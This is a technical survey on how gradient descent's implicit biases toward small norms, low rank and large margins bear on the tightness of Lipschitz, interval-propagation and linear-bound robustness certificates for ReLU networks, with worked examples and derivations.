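# Implicit regularization and the tightness of Lipschitz and interval certificates for neural networks

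## Lipschitz bounds, interval bounds and what makes them tight

A neural network classifier turns an input, such as the pixels of an image, into one score per class and picks the class with the highest score. Small, deliberately chosen changes to the input can change that choice, even when a person would not notice them. A certificate is a proved bound on how much the network's output can change when its input changes within a stated set, and it can rule out such errors. Exact certificates take too long to compute for all but small networks, so in practice people use upper bounds that are faster to compute and hope that these are close to the exact values.

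How tight these bounds are depends on the weights that training produces. A large network can usually fit its training data with many different sets of weights. Gradient descent, the standard training algorithm, tends towards weight matrices with small norms and low effective rank, and towards large margins between classes. Researchers call this implicit regularization, because the training objective contains no penalty that enforces it. These properties do not guarantee that a network is easy to certify, even though the bounds that are quick to compute multiply and add up weight sizes, and a matrix that acts in only one direction seems to leave little room for error. A network with two hidden neurons is a counterexample.

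### Networks, singular values and norms

A feed-forward ReLU network with k layers computes

f(x) = Wₖ ReLU(Wₖ₋₁ ⋯ ReLU(W₁x + b₁) ⋯ + bₖ₋₁) + bₖ,

where each Wᵢ is a matrix of weights, each bᵢ is a vector of biases, and ReLU(y) = max(0, y) acts on every coordinate separately. Each coordinate of a hidden layer is a neuron. A neuron is on when its pre-activation, the number that enters the ReLU, is positive, and off otherwise. As long as no neuron switches, the whole network is one affine function of x, so f is piecewise linear.

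Every matrix W has a singular value decomposition, which consists of perpendicular unit input vectors v₁, v₂, …, perpendicular unit output vectors u₁, u₂, …, and singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ ⋯ ≥ 0 such that Wvⱼ = σⱼuⱼ. The largest singular value, σ₁, is the spectral norm ‖W‖₂, the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector. The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of the squared singular values, and the nuclear norm is the sum of the singular values.

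The rank of W is the number of nonzero singular values, so a tiny change in W can change it. A matrix with singular values 1 and 0.001 has rank 2, although it behaves for most purposes like a matrix of rank 1. The stable rank, the squared Frobenius norm divided by the squared spectral norm, is barely affected by such small singular values and is 1.000001 for this matrix. It never exceeds the rank, and it equals 1 exactly when the rank is 1.

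### The Lipschitz constant and its cheapest bound

The Lipschitz constant L(f) is the largest ratio of output change to input change, ‖f(x) − f(y)‖ / ‖x − y‖, over all pairs of distinct inputs. The norm is the Euclidean one unless stated otherwise. If x and y may range only over a small region, the same ratio gives a local Lipschitz constant. For a ReLU network the chain rule turns the definition into a formula, which Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, state for general activations:

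L(f) = maxₓ ‖Wₖ Dₖ₋₁(x) Wₖ₋₁ ⋯ D₁(x) W₁‖₂.

Each Dᵢ(x) is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every neuron of layer i that is on at x and a 0 for every neuron that is off.

The spectral norm of a product is at most the product of the spectral norms, and the norm of each Dᵢ is at most 1. Therefore

L(f) ≤ ‖Wₖ‖₂ ⋯ ‖W₂‖₂ ‖W₁‖₂.

The right-hand side is the layer-norm product. It needs one singular value per layer and ignores the biases. The slack factor of a certificate is its upper bound divided by the true value, so a factor of 1 means the bound is exact and a larger factor means it is looser.

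The layer-norm product is exact only if some reachable pattern of on and off neurons maps the output direction that each layer amplifies most onto the input direction that the next layer amplifies most. Scaman and Virmaux expect this alignment to fail in practice, because the pattern acts as a diagonal matrix, which has a limited ability to turn one direction into another. When alignment fails, the bound can be arbitrarily loose. In *Lipschitz verification of neural networks through training*, Kuang, Xu and colleagues (2026) give the example ReLU(−1000·ReLU(1000x)). The inner ReLU is never negative, so the outer one never turns on and the function is zero everywhere. Its Lipschitz constant is therefore 0, but its layer-norm product is a million.

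Scaman and Virmaux proved that computing the exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard even for two-layer ReLU networks (one hidden layer). For the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms (the sum of the absolute coordinates and the largest of them), *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU networks* (2020) proves that even approximating the constant within a factor that grows almost linearly with the input dimension is hard. The same paper computes local constants exactly by mixed-integer programming, whose worst-case running time grows exponentially. In *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) extend the two-layer result to every ℓp norm. They note that with three or more layers, approximation within any constant factor is also NP-hard, so unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a slack factor below any fixed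 number for all three-layer networks.

These are worst-case results, and networks with special structure can avoid them. For example, Froese and colleagues also give a polynomial-time algorithm for the ℓ1 constant of input-convex networks, whose output is a convex function of the input. Gradient descent is not designed to produce worst-case networks, and it may produce structure that helps.

### From a Lipschitz bound to a certified radius

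A bound on L becomes a statement about a classifier through its score gap. Let i be the class that the network picks at x, and let g be its score minus the highest score of any other class. For a rival class j, the difference fᵢ − fⱼ is the inner product of f with a vector that has 1 in place i, −1 in place j and 0 elsewhere. That vector has length √2. A perturbation δ changes f by at most L‖δ‖, so it changes fᵢ − fⱼ by at most √2·L‖δ‖. The decision at x therefore survives every perturbation shorter than

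r = g / (√2·L).

Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, prove this and use it as a certificate, with any upper bound on L in place of L. They also give a sharper version that bounds only the layers before the last and multiplies that bound by the length of the difference between the last layer's weight rows for classes i and j.

If the bound L is too large by some factor, the certified radius shrinks by the same factor. With a score gap of 3 and a true Lipschitz constant of 1.5, the formula certifies a radius of about 1.41. For the same network, a bound 40 times too large gives L = 60 and a radius of 0.035.

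### Interval and linear bound propagation

The layer-norm product covers all inputs at once. The other two certificates start from one input and a region around it.

Interval bound propagation (IBP), in the form that *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2018) sets out, takes a box of inputs and pushes one lower and one upper bound per neuron through the network. Write the box as a centre c and a radius r, one entry of each per coordinate. A linear layer maps them to

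c′ = Wc + b and r′ = |W|r,

where |W| is W with every entry replaced by its absolute value. The reason is simple: if input coordinate j can move by rⱼ, it can move output i by |Wᵢⱼ|rⱼ, and in the worst case all these moves push the same way. ReLU never decreases, so it maps an interval [l, u] to [ReLU(l), ReLU(u)], and the midpoint and half-width of the result are the next centre and radius. That is the whole method. Crude as it looks, *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) still places it at the core of all recent state-of-the-art certified training, meaning training that aims at networks one can certify.

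For a single layer the rule gives the smallest possible box. From the second layer on, the box can be too large, because it doesn't record how the neurons depend on one another. It contains combinations of neuron values that no input produces, and the next layer takes its worst case over those as well. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) measures this looseness by propagation tightness, which is the width of the smallest box that contains the true outputs divided by the width of the IBP box. A value of 1 means exact and a value near 0 means loose, so tightness is the reciprocal of the slack factor for widths. The paper gives an example of a small network whose rival score stays at least 0.3 below the winning score over the whole input square. IBP can show only that the rival leads by no more than 0.6, so it fails to certify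 the network even though the network is robust on that square.

Linear bound propagation keeps some of what a box forgets, by bounding each neuron with linear functions instead of constants. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, sort the neurons by their pre-activation bounds l and u. If l ≥ 0 the neuron is always on and passes y through; if u ≤ 0 it is always off and returns 0. Neither case costs anything. A neuron with l < 0 < u is undecided (many papers call it unstable), and there ReLU(y) lies between two lines:

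ay ≤ ReLU(y) ≤ u(y − l)/(u − l), for any slope a from 0 to 1.

Weng and colleagues give the upper and lower lines the same slope. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) introduces CROWN, which sets the lower line's slope a to 1 when u ≥ |l| and to 0 otherwise. This choice minimizes the area between the lower line and the ReLU.

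The method then works backwards from the output. For an upper bound, it replaces each undecided neuron by its upper line where the neuron enters with a positive weight and by its lower line where the weight is negative, layer after layer, until only a linear function of x remains. The maximum of that function over a box or a ball has a closed form. Contributions of the same input coordinate through different neurons can cancel before the method takes this maximum. IBP loses this cancellation because it takes the worst case at every layer. The backward method takes about m²n³ operations for m layers of n neurons.

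### A network that computes |x|

Take one input, two hidden neurons and no biases:

f(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) = |x|.

The first weight matrix is the column (1, −1) and the second is the row (1, 1). The slope of f is 1 or −1 everywhere except at zero, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. Each matrix has a single nonzero singular value, √2, so the layer-norm product is √2·√2 = 2 and its slack factor is 2.

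The first layer sends every input along the direction (1, −1)/√2, while the second layer is most sensitive to the direction (1, 1)/√2. These directions are perpendicular, so without the ReLUs the network would output zero. For positive x, the ReLU switches the second neuron off and leaves (1, 0)/√2, whose inner product with (1, 1)/√2 is ½. The true stretch is therefore √2·√2·½ = 1. The product of the layer norms has 1 in place of the ½, which gives 2.

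When x ranges over [−1, 1], the true outputs fill [0, 1]. IBP starts from centre 0 and radius 1, gives both pre-activations the interval [−1, 1], and after the ReLU gives both neurons [0, 1]. The output layer adds the two intervals and returns [0, 2]. An output of 2 would require both neurons to equal 1 at once, but at least one of them is always 0. The true interval is half as wide as the IBP interval, so propagation tightness is ½.

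Linear bounds do better. Both neurons are undecided with l = −1 and u = 1, so their upper lines are (x + 1)/2 and (−x + 1)/2, which sum to 1 for every x. The lower lines with a = 1 are x and −x, which sum to 0. The certified range is therefore [0, 1], which is exact, partly because the input interval is symmetric. On [−1, 2], CROWN's rule uses slope 1 for one lower line and slope 0 for the other, and certifies [−1, 2] although the true range is [0, 2]. Slope 0 for both would again give the exact range.

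So two of the three bounds are off by a factor of 2, even though the weights look very regular. Both matrices have rank one. The scalar input forces this, but nothing changes if x is replaced by v·x for a unit vector v in any number of dimensions, since the first matrix then has rows v and −v and still has rank one. The weights are also balanced, meaning that each neuron's incoming and outgoing weights have the same size, so none of the slack in the |x| network comes from imbalance. Imbalance can easily loosen the layer-norm product. Multiplying one neuron's incoming weights by 1000 and dividing its outgoing weights by 1000 leaves the function unchanged but can make the product much larger. Kuang and colleagues use this rescaling to show that every ReLU network has an equivalent network with an arbitrarily large product.

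With one hidden layer, no other weights that compute |x| give a smaller product of norms. Let aᵢ be the incoming and wᵢ the outgoing weight of neuron i, with any biases. Far to the right, the neurons with aᵢ > 0 are on, those with aᵢ < 0 are off, and the slope is 1, so the products wᵢaᵢ over the first group sum to 1. Far to the left, the second group is on and its products sum to −1. The absolute values |wᵢaᵢ| therefore sum to at least 2, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives ‖w‖‖a‖ ≥ 2. Hence ‖w‖² + ‖a‖² ≥ 2‖w‖‖a‖ ≥ 4. The network above has 2 + 2 = 4, the smallest total squared weight that can produce |x|. Even training that minimized the total squared weight exactly would therefore leave a slack factor of 2.

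The problem remains with other norms and deeper networks. *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples* (2018) proves the same lower bound of 2 for |x| when each layer is measured in the ℓ∞ norm. *Sorting out Lipschitz function approximation* (2018) covers the Euclidean norm at any depth but gives no numerical bound. If every layer has spectral norm at most 1 and the activations are monotone and act coordinate by coordinate, a network whose gradient has length 1 almost everywhere must be linear, so it cannot represent |x|. For IBP, *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (2023) cites a 2022 proof that ReLU networks cannot encode the convex piecewise-linear functions so that interval analysis is exact. It adds that CROWN-type linear bounds can be exact for all such functions of one variable, given a suitable network.

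The layer-wise bound is somewhat looser for networks that learn |x| by gradient descent than for the hand-built network. *ExLipBaB* (2026), which computes Lipschitz constants exactly, trained unconstrained ReLU networks on samples of |x| from 20 random initializations. Most had a true constant very close to 1, but the layer-wise bound overestimated the true constant by almost 200% on average, a slack factor of nearly 3.

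### Two ways for a certificate to disappoint

People call a certificate loose when it proves too little, which can happen for two unrelated reasons. The bound may exceed the true value, as it does for |x|, or the true value may be so large relative to the score gap that even an exact bound would prove too little.

A linear classifier shows the second failure on its own. Let the two scores be w·x and −w·x. The Lipschitz constant is √2‖w‖, the layer-norm product equals it, and the certified radius is |w·x|/‖w‖, which is the exact distance from x to the decision boundary. If that distance is 0.001, the certified radius is also 0.001, with a slack factor of 1. Shrinking w does not enlarge the radius, because the radius depends on the ratio of the score gap to the Lipschitz constant, and both shrink by the same factor.

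Conversely, a network can be robust even when its bound is loose. Mao and colleagues observe that adversarial training, which trains on inputs perturbed to attack the network, typically yields networks that resist attacks well but remain hard to certify. They also distinguish propagation tightness from the size of the IBP box, since a box can be exact and still very large.

Tsuzuku and colleagues measured the two failures separately on a small convolutional image classifier that they had trained without regularization. The layer-by-layer bound was about 39.9 times the largest gradient they could find anywhere. Going from the global to the local constant gained only a factor of 1.13, and going from there to the smallest successful attack gained another 1.82. These factors are estimates. The search may have missed the largest gradient, in which case 39.9 overstates the slack, and the nearest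 adversarial input may be closer than the one the attack found. But the first factor is so much larger than the other two that the overall picture still holds. The median certified radius was 0.012 and the median attack had length 0.97, a gap of about 80 times. By these estimates, slack in the bound accounts for a factor of about 40, and everything else for a factor of about 2. Even with no slack, the median certified radius could not exceed 0.97 without a different network.

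Implicit regularization could in principle tighten certificates or increase the radius available to certify. A preference for small norms and low rank might tighten them by bringing the slack factor down towards 1, or propagation tightness up towards 1, in networks trained without certification in mind. A preference for large margins might increase the radius by raising the score gap relative to the true Lipschitz constant. Each of these claims needs its own evidence.

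## Which norms, ranks and margins gradient descent favours

Different theorems, about different models, show that gradient descent favours small norms, low rank or large margins. Low rank and small norms conflict in at least one simple problem, where gradient descent lowers the rank while every norm grows. Most of the theorems describe gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent as the step size goes to zero.

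### Matrix factorization: nuclear norm or rank

The simplest model in which gradient descent can reach solutions of different ranks is a linear network that reconstructs a matrix. Matrix completion is the task of filling in a matrix's missing entries from the known ones. The network represents the unknown matrix as a product W = W₂W₁, with both factors large enough to allow any rank, and is trained by gradient descent on the squared error at the known entries. Many matrices fit those entries exactly, so the training algorithm determines which one the network learns.

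In *Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization*, Gunasekar, Woodworth and colleagues (2017) used gradient descent on a matrix factorization to recover symmetric 50-by-50 matrices of rank 2 from 300 random linear measurements, far fewer than the 1,275 free entries. Starting close to zero and taking small steps, gradient descent still reconstructed the matrix well, and its solutions had nearly the smallest possible nuclear norm. They conjectured that, in general, gradient descent converges to the smallest-nuclear-norm matrix that fits the measurements as the step size and starting weights shrink to zero. Their proof covers only measurement matrices that commute. Such matrices share one set of eigenvectors, so each eigenvalue of the solution evolves along a fixed direction. In matrix completion, each measurement is a single entry, and these measurements generally do not commute, so the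 proof left that case open.

Arora, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization*, looked at the path of training instead of its end point. For a product of N matrices that start out balanced, they showed that each singular value of W obeys

dσᵣ/dt = −N · σᵣ^(2−2/N) · ⟨∇ℓ(W), uᵣvᵣᵀ⟩,

where ℓ is the loss and the last factor measures how much the loss would change if that component grew. With N = 1 the power of σᵣ is zero, and the loss alone sets the speed. With N = 2 the speed is proportional to σᵣ itself, so large singular values grow quickly and small ones hardly move. With N = 3 the power is 4/3 and the gap widens faster. In the case of a single measurement, once the singular vectors have stopped turning, the equation has a closed solution. For two factors, a singular value that the loss pushes half as hard as the leading one grows only 100-fold while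 the leading one grows 10,000-fold. For three or more factors it stays below a fixed ceiling however large the leading one becomes.

This matters only when training starts from a small initialization. Li, Luo and Lyu (2020), in *Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization*, analyse a case where the whole target matrix is known and training starts from α times the identity. A component of size μ then appears rather suddenly, at time log(1/α)/(2μ). For α = 10⁻⁶, a component of size 4 appears at about time 1.7 and one of size 1 at about 6.9, and in between the learned matrix has nearly rank one. Under some further assumptions, they show that two-factor training from an infinitesimal start follows a greedy procedure, which first searches for a rank-one fit and raises the rank by one whenever it stops at a point that is not a minimum. They use this result to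 construct a counterexample to the nuclear-norm conjecture.

Arora and colleagues completed random 100-by-100 matrices of rank 5 and rank 10, and their results show when the nuclear-norm and low-rank accounts predict different solutions. With many known entries, the true low-rank matrix also has the smallest nuclear norm, and factorizations of every depth recovered it. With fewer known entries, the factorizations produced matrices with lower effective rank but higher nuclear norm than the minimum-nuclear-norm solution. This effect was stronger with three factors than with two.

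Razin and Cohen (2020) proved this in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms*, using a 2-by-2 matrix example. The off-diagonal entries are both known to be 1 and the lower right entry is known to be 0, so every exact fit has rows (w, 1) and (1, 0), with w free. At w = 0, both singular values are 1, and the nuclear, Frobenius and spectral norms are all minimal. At w = 10, the singular values are about 10.1 and 0.099, and the stable rank drops from 2 to 1.0001.

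Gradient flow on a balanced factorization cannot change the sign of the determinant of W, yet every exact fit has determinant −1. If the determinant starts out positive, which happens with probability one half under common random initializations, it stays positive while the lower right entry goes to 0 and the off-diagonal entries go to 1. The product of the upper left entry w and the lower right entry must then exceed the product of the off-diagonal entries, so w must go to infinity. Razin and Cohen prove that every norm grows at least in proportion to one over the square root of the loss, up to constants, while the effective rank falls to the lowest value that the fitting matrices approach. If the target for the lower right entry is a small number ε instead of 0, the growth can stop at a finite level, of order 1/|ε| or higher.

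The Lipschitz constant of a linear network is the spectral norm of W, so in this example training lowers the rank and makes the network more sensitive. Low rank doesn't by itself keep the true Lipschitz constant small, whatever its effect on the slack factor.

The rank results are also about the product W, whereas a layer-wise certificate is computed from the factors. In a balanced factorization with N factors, the singular values of each factor are the N-th roots of those of W. If W has singular values 1 and 0.001 and there are three factors, each factor has singular values 1 and 0.1. The stable rank of each factor is still only 1.01, but a certificate that sums absolute entries has to include a larger second component than it would for W.

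Razin and Cohen also found a preference for low rank in experiments with tensor factorization, which corresponds to a type of nonlinear convolutional network. *Understanding Deep Learning via Notions of Rank* (2024) supplies theory for that case, but that theory concerns the rank of the input-output mapping, not of each layer.

### Margins in homogeneous networks

Classifiers behave differently from matrix completion because their usual loss has no minimum. In a ReLU network with k layers and no biases, multiplying all weights by a positive number c multiplies the output by cᵏ. Such networks are called homogeneous. Once a homogeneous network classifies every training point correctly, scaling up its weights always reduces the logistic loss (the standard classification loss, which shrinks exponentially as the correct score rises). The weights therefore grow without limit, and only their direction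 can converge.

The parameter margin compares directions. It is the smallest correct-class score over the training set after one scales the whole weight vector θ to unit norm. Maximizing it is the same as solving

minimize ½‖θ‖² subject to qₙ(θ) ≥ 1 for every training point n,

where qₙ is the score of point n in favour of its correct class. *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2019) connects gradient flow to the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) points of this problem. At a KKT point there are numbers λₙ ≥ 0 with

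θ = Σₙ λₙ∇qₙ(θ), and λₙ = 0 unless qₙ(θ) = 1.

The weights are a combination of the score gradients at only the training points with the smallest score. This result and *Directional convergence and alignment in deep learning* (2020) together show that gradient flow converges in direction to weights of this form, provided that it reaches a low enough loss with all training points classified correctly.

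A KKT point satisfies a necessary condition for the largest margin but may not attain it. Suppose a network with two hidden neurons is trained on two inputs of length 1 at an angle of 100°, both in the positive class. Each neuron starts along a different input, with a positive outgoing weight. The inner product of the inputs is −0.17, so each neuron is inactive on the other input. Its gradient is therefore a multiple of its own input, and it stays on that line. This network needs a total squared weight of 4 to give both points a score of 1. A single neuron halfway between the inputs needs only 2/cos 50° ≈ 3.11, and it also stays on its line if it starts there. Both solutions are KKT points, but the parameter margin is 0.25 with two neurons and 0.32 with one. The initialization determines which solution gradient descent reaches, and therefore whether the first weight matrix has rank two or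 rank one.

### Balance and the norm of two-layer networks

For networks with one hidden layer it is possible to say more precisely what a small total squared weight means. Write the network as

f(x) = Σₖ aₖ ReLU(wₖ·x),

with any bias included in wₖ through a constant extra input. For each neuron, aₖ² + ‖wₖ‖² is at least 2|aₖ|‖wₖ‖, with equality exactly when |aₖ| = ‖wₖ‖. Rescaling a neuron to reach equality leaves f unchanged. The smallest total squared weight that computes a given function is therefore twice the smallest possible value of Σₖ|aₖ|‖wₖ‖. This sum behaves like an ℓ1 norm over neurons, and it favours functions built from few of them.

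Gradient flow keeps neurons balanced if they start balanced. Let ℓₙ′ be the derivative of the loss at training point n with respect to the output. Then

d(aₖ²)/dt = −2 Σₙ ℓₙ′ aₖ ReLU(wₖ·xₙ),

d(‖wₖ‖²)/dt = −2 Σₙ ℓₙ′ aₖ (wₖ·xₙ), summed over the points where the neuron is on.

The two right-hand sides are equal because ReLU(y) is y when the neuron is on and 0 when it is off. So aₖ² − ‖wₖ‖² stays constant. In deeper networks, summing over neurons shows that the difference between the squared Frobenius norms of adjacent layers also stays constant. For linear layers, the whole matrix Wₖ₊₁ᵀWₖ₊₁ − WₖWₖᵀ stays constant. Ji and Telgarsky (2018), in *Gradient descent aligns the layers of deep linear networks*, credit these facts to earlier work and use them to show that the layers of deep linear classifiers become rank-one and aligned.

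Gradient descent takes finite steps, and a step of size η changes aₖ² − ‖wₖ‖² by η² times the corresponding difference of squared gradients. For small η this is a slow drift. The conservation law also preserves any initial imbalance. Under the logistic loss the weights grow while the difference stays fixed, so the imbalance becomes negligible relative to them. This fits the lemma in *Gradient Descent on Two-layer Nets* (2021) that every neuron has |aₖ| = ‖wₖ‖ at KKT directions of two-layer networks with leaky ReLUs (which pass on a fraction of each negative input). With a squared loss the weights can stop growing, and the initial imbalance can remain.

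Weight decay drives aₖ² − ‖wₖ‖² to zero. It shrinks every weight a little at each step, or equivalently adds the penalty (λ/2)‖θ‖² to the loss. This adds −2λaₖ² to the first derivative above and −2λ‖wₖ‖² to the second, so the difference decays like e^(−2λt). With λ = 0.0005 and a step size of 0.1, it falls to 1% of its initial value after about 46,000 steps. Strictly speaking, weight decay is explicit regularization, but it is so common that we would learn little about ordinary networks from a result that excludes it.

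For wide networks, gradient flow can reach the best margin and not just a stationary point. In *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Wide Two-layer Neural Networks*, Chizat and Bach (2020) let the number of hidden neurons go to infinity and start them in all directions. If training converges in direction, the limit has the largest margin among all functions whose variation norm is at most 1. For ReLU networks, this norm equals the smallest Σₖ|aₖ|‖wₖ‖ up to a factor of 2. The theorem assumes convergence, gives no rate, and in its main version needs a smoother activation, such as the squared ReLU. For the ordinary ReLU, they prove a weaker theorem under an assumption they call arguably too strong.

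Their experiments with 1,000 hidden ReLU neurons nonetheless agree well with the theory. One of them shows that the scale of the initial weights also matters. When these weights were very large, the network first approached the maximum-margin classifier of its linearization around them and only later moved to the one that the theorem describes, so stopping early gives a network with a different implicit bias.

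The norm that two-layer training favours has a direct link to certificates. For a balanced network without biases, let W be the matrix with rows wₖ and a the vector of outgoing weights. Then

L(f) ≤ ‖a‖₂‖W‖₂ ≤ ‖a‖₂‖W‖_F = Σₖ|aₖ|‖wₖ‖.

The second expression is the layer-norm product, which is the certificate, so a preference for a small sum on the right lowers an upper bound on the certificate. That does not by itself bring the certificate closer to L(f). For the |x| network of the previous section, the chain is 1 ≤ 2 ≤ 2, so the certificate is twice L(f) even though the sum is already at its minimum.

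### Rank in ReLU networks

Deep linear classifiers end up with rank-one layers. Nar and Sastry (2019), in *Persistency of Excitation for Robustness of Neural Networks*, prove that this also holds when training with weight decay, for any differentiable loss, as long as the output is a single number and gradient descent converges from a random start. The result does not hold for ReLU networks in general.

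Take the inputs e₁ = (1, 0) in the positive class and e₂ = (0, 1) in the negative class, and a two-layer ReLU network without biases. At a KKT point each incoming weight vector satisfies

wₖ = aₖ(λ₁e₁ [if neuron k is on at e₁] − λ₂e₂ [if it is on at e₂]).

If aₖ is positive, the second coordinate of wₖ cannot be positive, so the neuron is off at e₂ and wₖ points along e₁. By the same reasoning, wₖ points along e₂ if aₖ is negative. The network needs neurons of both kinds to classify both points correctly. At every KKT point, the first weight matrix therefore has rank two and two equal singular values, so its stable rank is exactly 2.

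Two neurons with incoming weights (1, −1) and (−1, 1) give a rank-one solution, since they can compute the linear function x₁ − x₂, which fits both points. But this network needs a total squared weight of about 5.66 even when balanced, compared with 4 for the rank-two solution, so the preference for small norms works against low rank here.

In this pair, the network of higher rank is easier to certify. The rank-two network computes ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₂). Its Lipschitz constant and layer-norm product are both √2, so the bound is exact. The rank-one network has the same Lipschitz constant, but its layer-norm product is 2√2, so the bound is too large by a factor of 2, as it is for the |x| network.

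Depth can bring back a preference for low rank. Timor, Vardi and Shamir found this effect, and a short version of the argument goes as follows. Suppose all inputs have length at most 1, and some ReLU network with m layers gives every training point a correct score of at least 1. Let P be the product of its Frobenius norms. One can extend it to k layers by splitting its output f into ReLU(f) and ReLU(−f), passing the pair along through identity matrices and subtracting at the end. This costs a factor of √2 for every added layer, plus one more for the split, so the product becomes P·√2^(k−m+1). The k-layer network of smallest total squared weight can't have a larger product than that. On the other hand, its spectral norms must multiply to at least 1, or the scores could not reach 1. Dividing the two and squaring gives

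geometric mean of the layers' stable ranks ≤ 2·(P²·2^(1−m))^(1/k).

As k grows, the right-hand side tends to 2. For m = 3 and P = 100, it is about 9.6 with 5 layers, 3.0 with 20 and 2.2 with 100. The conclusion is about an average, so a few layers may have a much higher rank. It also assumes the smallest possible weights, while the gradient flow theorem guarantees only a stationary point.

Galanti and colleagues have given another explanation for the bias towards low-rank weights, based on weight decay. In a fully connected layer, each training example contributes a matrix of rank one to the gradient, so a batch of B examples gives a gradient of rank at most B. With step size η and weight decay λ, each step multiplies the old weights by 1 − ηλ and then subtracts a multiple of that gradient. After n steps, the weights equal the weights from n steps earlier, multiplied by (1 − ηλ)ⁿ, plus a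 matrix of rank at most nB.

How much this argument restricts the rank depends on η, λ and the batch size B. With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, the old weights take about 92,000 steps to shrink to 1% of their original size, so the argument only limits the rank to 92,000·B, which is no restriction on a layer with a thousand neurons. Guaranteeing a rank of about 100 with the same accuracy would require single-example batches and ηλ near 0.045, roughly 900 times the value in this example. Real layers may have a much lower rank than this argument can guarantee.

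There is some evidence from ordinary nonlinear networks. Ji and Telgarsky report a preliminary experiment in which a form of alignment appears in AlexNet, a standard convolutional network, on the CIFAR-10 image dataset. Nar and Sastry cite empirical work by Martin and Mahoney, among others, in which the signals inside trained networks are low-dimensional. This is weaker evidence than low-rank weights would be, because a full-rank matrix also produces low-dimensional outputs when its inputs are low-dimensional. A certificate also has to cover inputs off the data, where the remaining directions of the weights affect the output.

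### Other optimizers favour other norms

The results so far are about gradient descent, which measures the length of a step in the Euclidean norm. Other methods measure length in a different norm and take the step of a given length that lowers the loss fastest. The ℓ1 norm gives coordinate descent, which changes only the weight with the largest gradient. The ℓ∞ norm gives sign descent, which changes every weight by the same amount. *Flavors of Margin* (2024) extends the KKT theorem to all such methods on homogeneous networks. If the direction of the weights converges, its limit is a KKT point of the margin problem with the method's norm in place of the Euclidean one.

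For a linear classifier with a single training point x = (3, 1), starting from zero, gradient descent moves the weights w along (3, 1), coordinate descent along (1, 0) and sign descent along (1, 1). The distance from x to the decision boundary is |w·x| divided by the ℓ1 norm of w for ℓ∞ perturbations, the ℓ∞ norm for ℓ1 perturbations, and the Euclidean norm for Euclidean perturbations.

| Method | Direction of w | ℓ∞ distance | Euclidean distance | ℓ1 distance |
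|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate descent | (1, 0) | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Gradient descent | (3, 1) | 2.50 | 3.16 | 3.33 |
| Sign descent | (1, 1) | 2.00 | 2.83 | 4.00 |

Each method has the largest distance in one column. Interval bounds are usually used for ℓ∞ perturbations, where sign descent does worst because it limits only the largest weight, so all the others can grow just as large.

People rarely train large networks with plain gradient descent. Adam, a very common optimizer, divides a running average of the gradient by the root of a running average of its square. Without the averaging, this ratio is just the sign of the gradient, so Adam becomes sign descent, and its natural margin problem involves the largest single weight. In practice Adam does average, so this limiting case is only a guide to its behaviour.

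Muon, a newer optimizer for weight matrices, replaces the singular values of each layer's update with approximately 1. Without momentum, this is steepest descent in the largest spectral norm of any layer. The corresponding margin problem is to minimize that norm while keeping scores at least 1. Because scale can be shifted between the layers of a homogeneous network without changing its function, this is equivalent to minimizing the product of the layers' spectral norms. For a classifier with a single output, the score divided by this product is a certified radius, given by the certificate that takes the least compute. An optimizer of this kind would therefore be implicitly biased towards increasing this radius at the training point where it is smallest. This is an inference from the theorem, and it requires the direction to converge. The limit may also be a poor stationary point, and a larger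 certified radius doesn't require a smaller slack factor.

### Large steps and flat minima

Step size also affects which minima gradient descent favours, separately from the norm that measures the steps. Gradient descent with step size η can settle at a minimum only if the largest eigenvalue of the loss's Hessian there is at most 2/η. Otherwise, small deviations grow from step to step. Large steps therefore rule out sharply curved minima and leave those called flat.

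Flatness limits how steep the network can be at the training points. Let the loss be half the sum of squared errors, and let the network fit all points exactly. The largest eigenvalue is then at least the squared length of the gradient of f(xₙ) with respect to the weights, for every training point xₙ. The part of that gradient that belongs to the first layer has length ‖g‖‖xₙ‖, where g is the gradient with respect to the first layer's pre-activations. The slope in the input is W₁ᵀg. Combining these gives

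‖∇ₓf(xₙ)‖ ≤ ‖W₁‖₂ · √(2/η) / ‖xₙ‖.

With η = 0.01, inputs of norm 10 and a first layer of spectral norm 2, the slope at a training point is at most 2.83. If the loss is an average over 50,000 points instead of a sum, the bound for a single point grows by a factor of √50,000, to about 632, which is too loose to be informative.

The bound does not constrain the network away from the training points. A hidden neuron that is off at every training point contributes nothing to the loss or its derivatives, so its outgoing weight can be arbitrarily large without making the minimum sharper. Such neurons can easily exist in high dimension. For example, given a million random training inputs of length 1 in 1,000 dimensions and a random unit vector v, the components v·xₙ have a standard deviation of about 0.03, so the neuron ReLU(v·x − 0.5) is almost certainly off at all of them. But moving a typical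 training input slightly more than 0.5 along v switches the neuron on. Training may not leave such a neuron with a large outgoing weight, but flatness doesn't prevent it. A global Lipschitz certificate has to account for the neuron even though it is off at every training point.

Nar and Sastry give a global bound on the Lipschitz constant of two-layer ReLU networks that converge on the squared loss from a random start, provided that the training points activating each hidden neuron span the whole input space. When the hidden biases end at zero, the bound simplifies to 2n/(ηλ), where η is the step size, n is the largest number of neurons that any input activates at once, and λ is the smallest eigenvalue, across all hidden neurons, of Σxxᵀ over the training points that activate the neuron. Larger steps therefore give a smaller bound. If the points for even one neuron don't span the input space,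 λ is zero and the bound is infinite. Nar and Sastry argue that this is usually the case, because images and sound are low-dimensional and gradient descent makes the signals in deeper layers low-dimensional too. On this view, low rank inside the network removes the condition that would have kept its slopes small.

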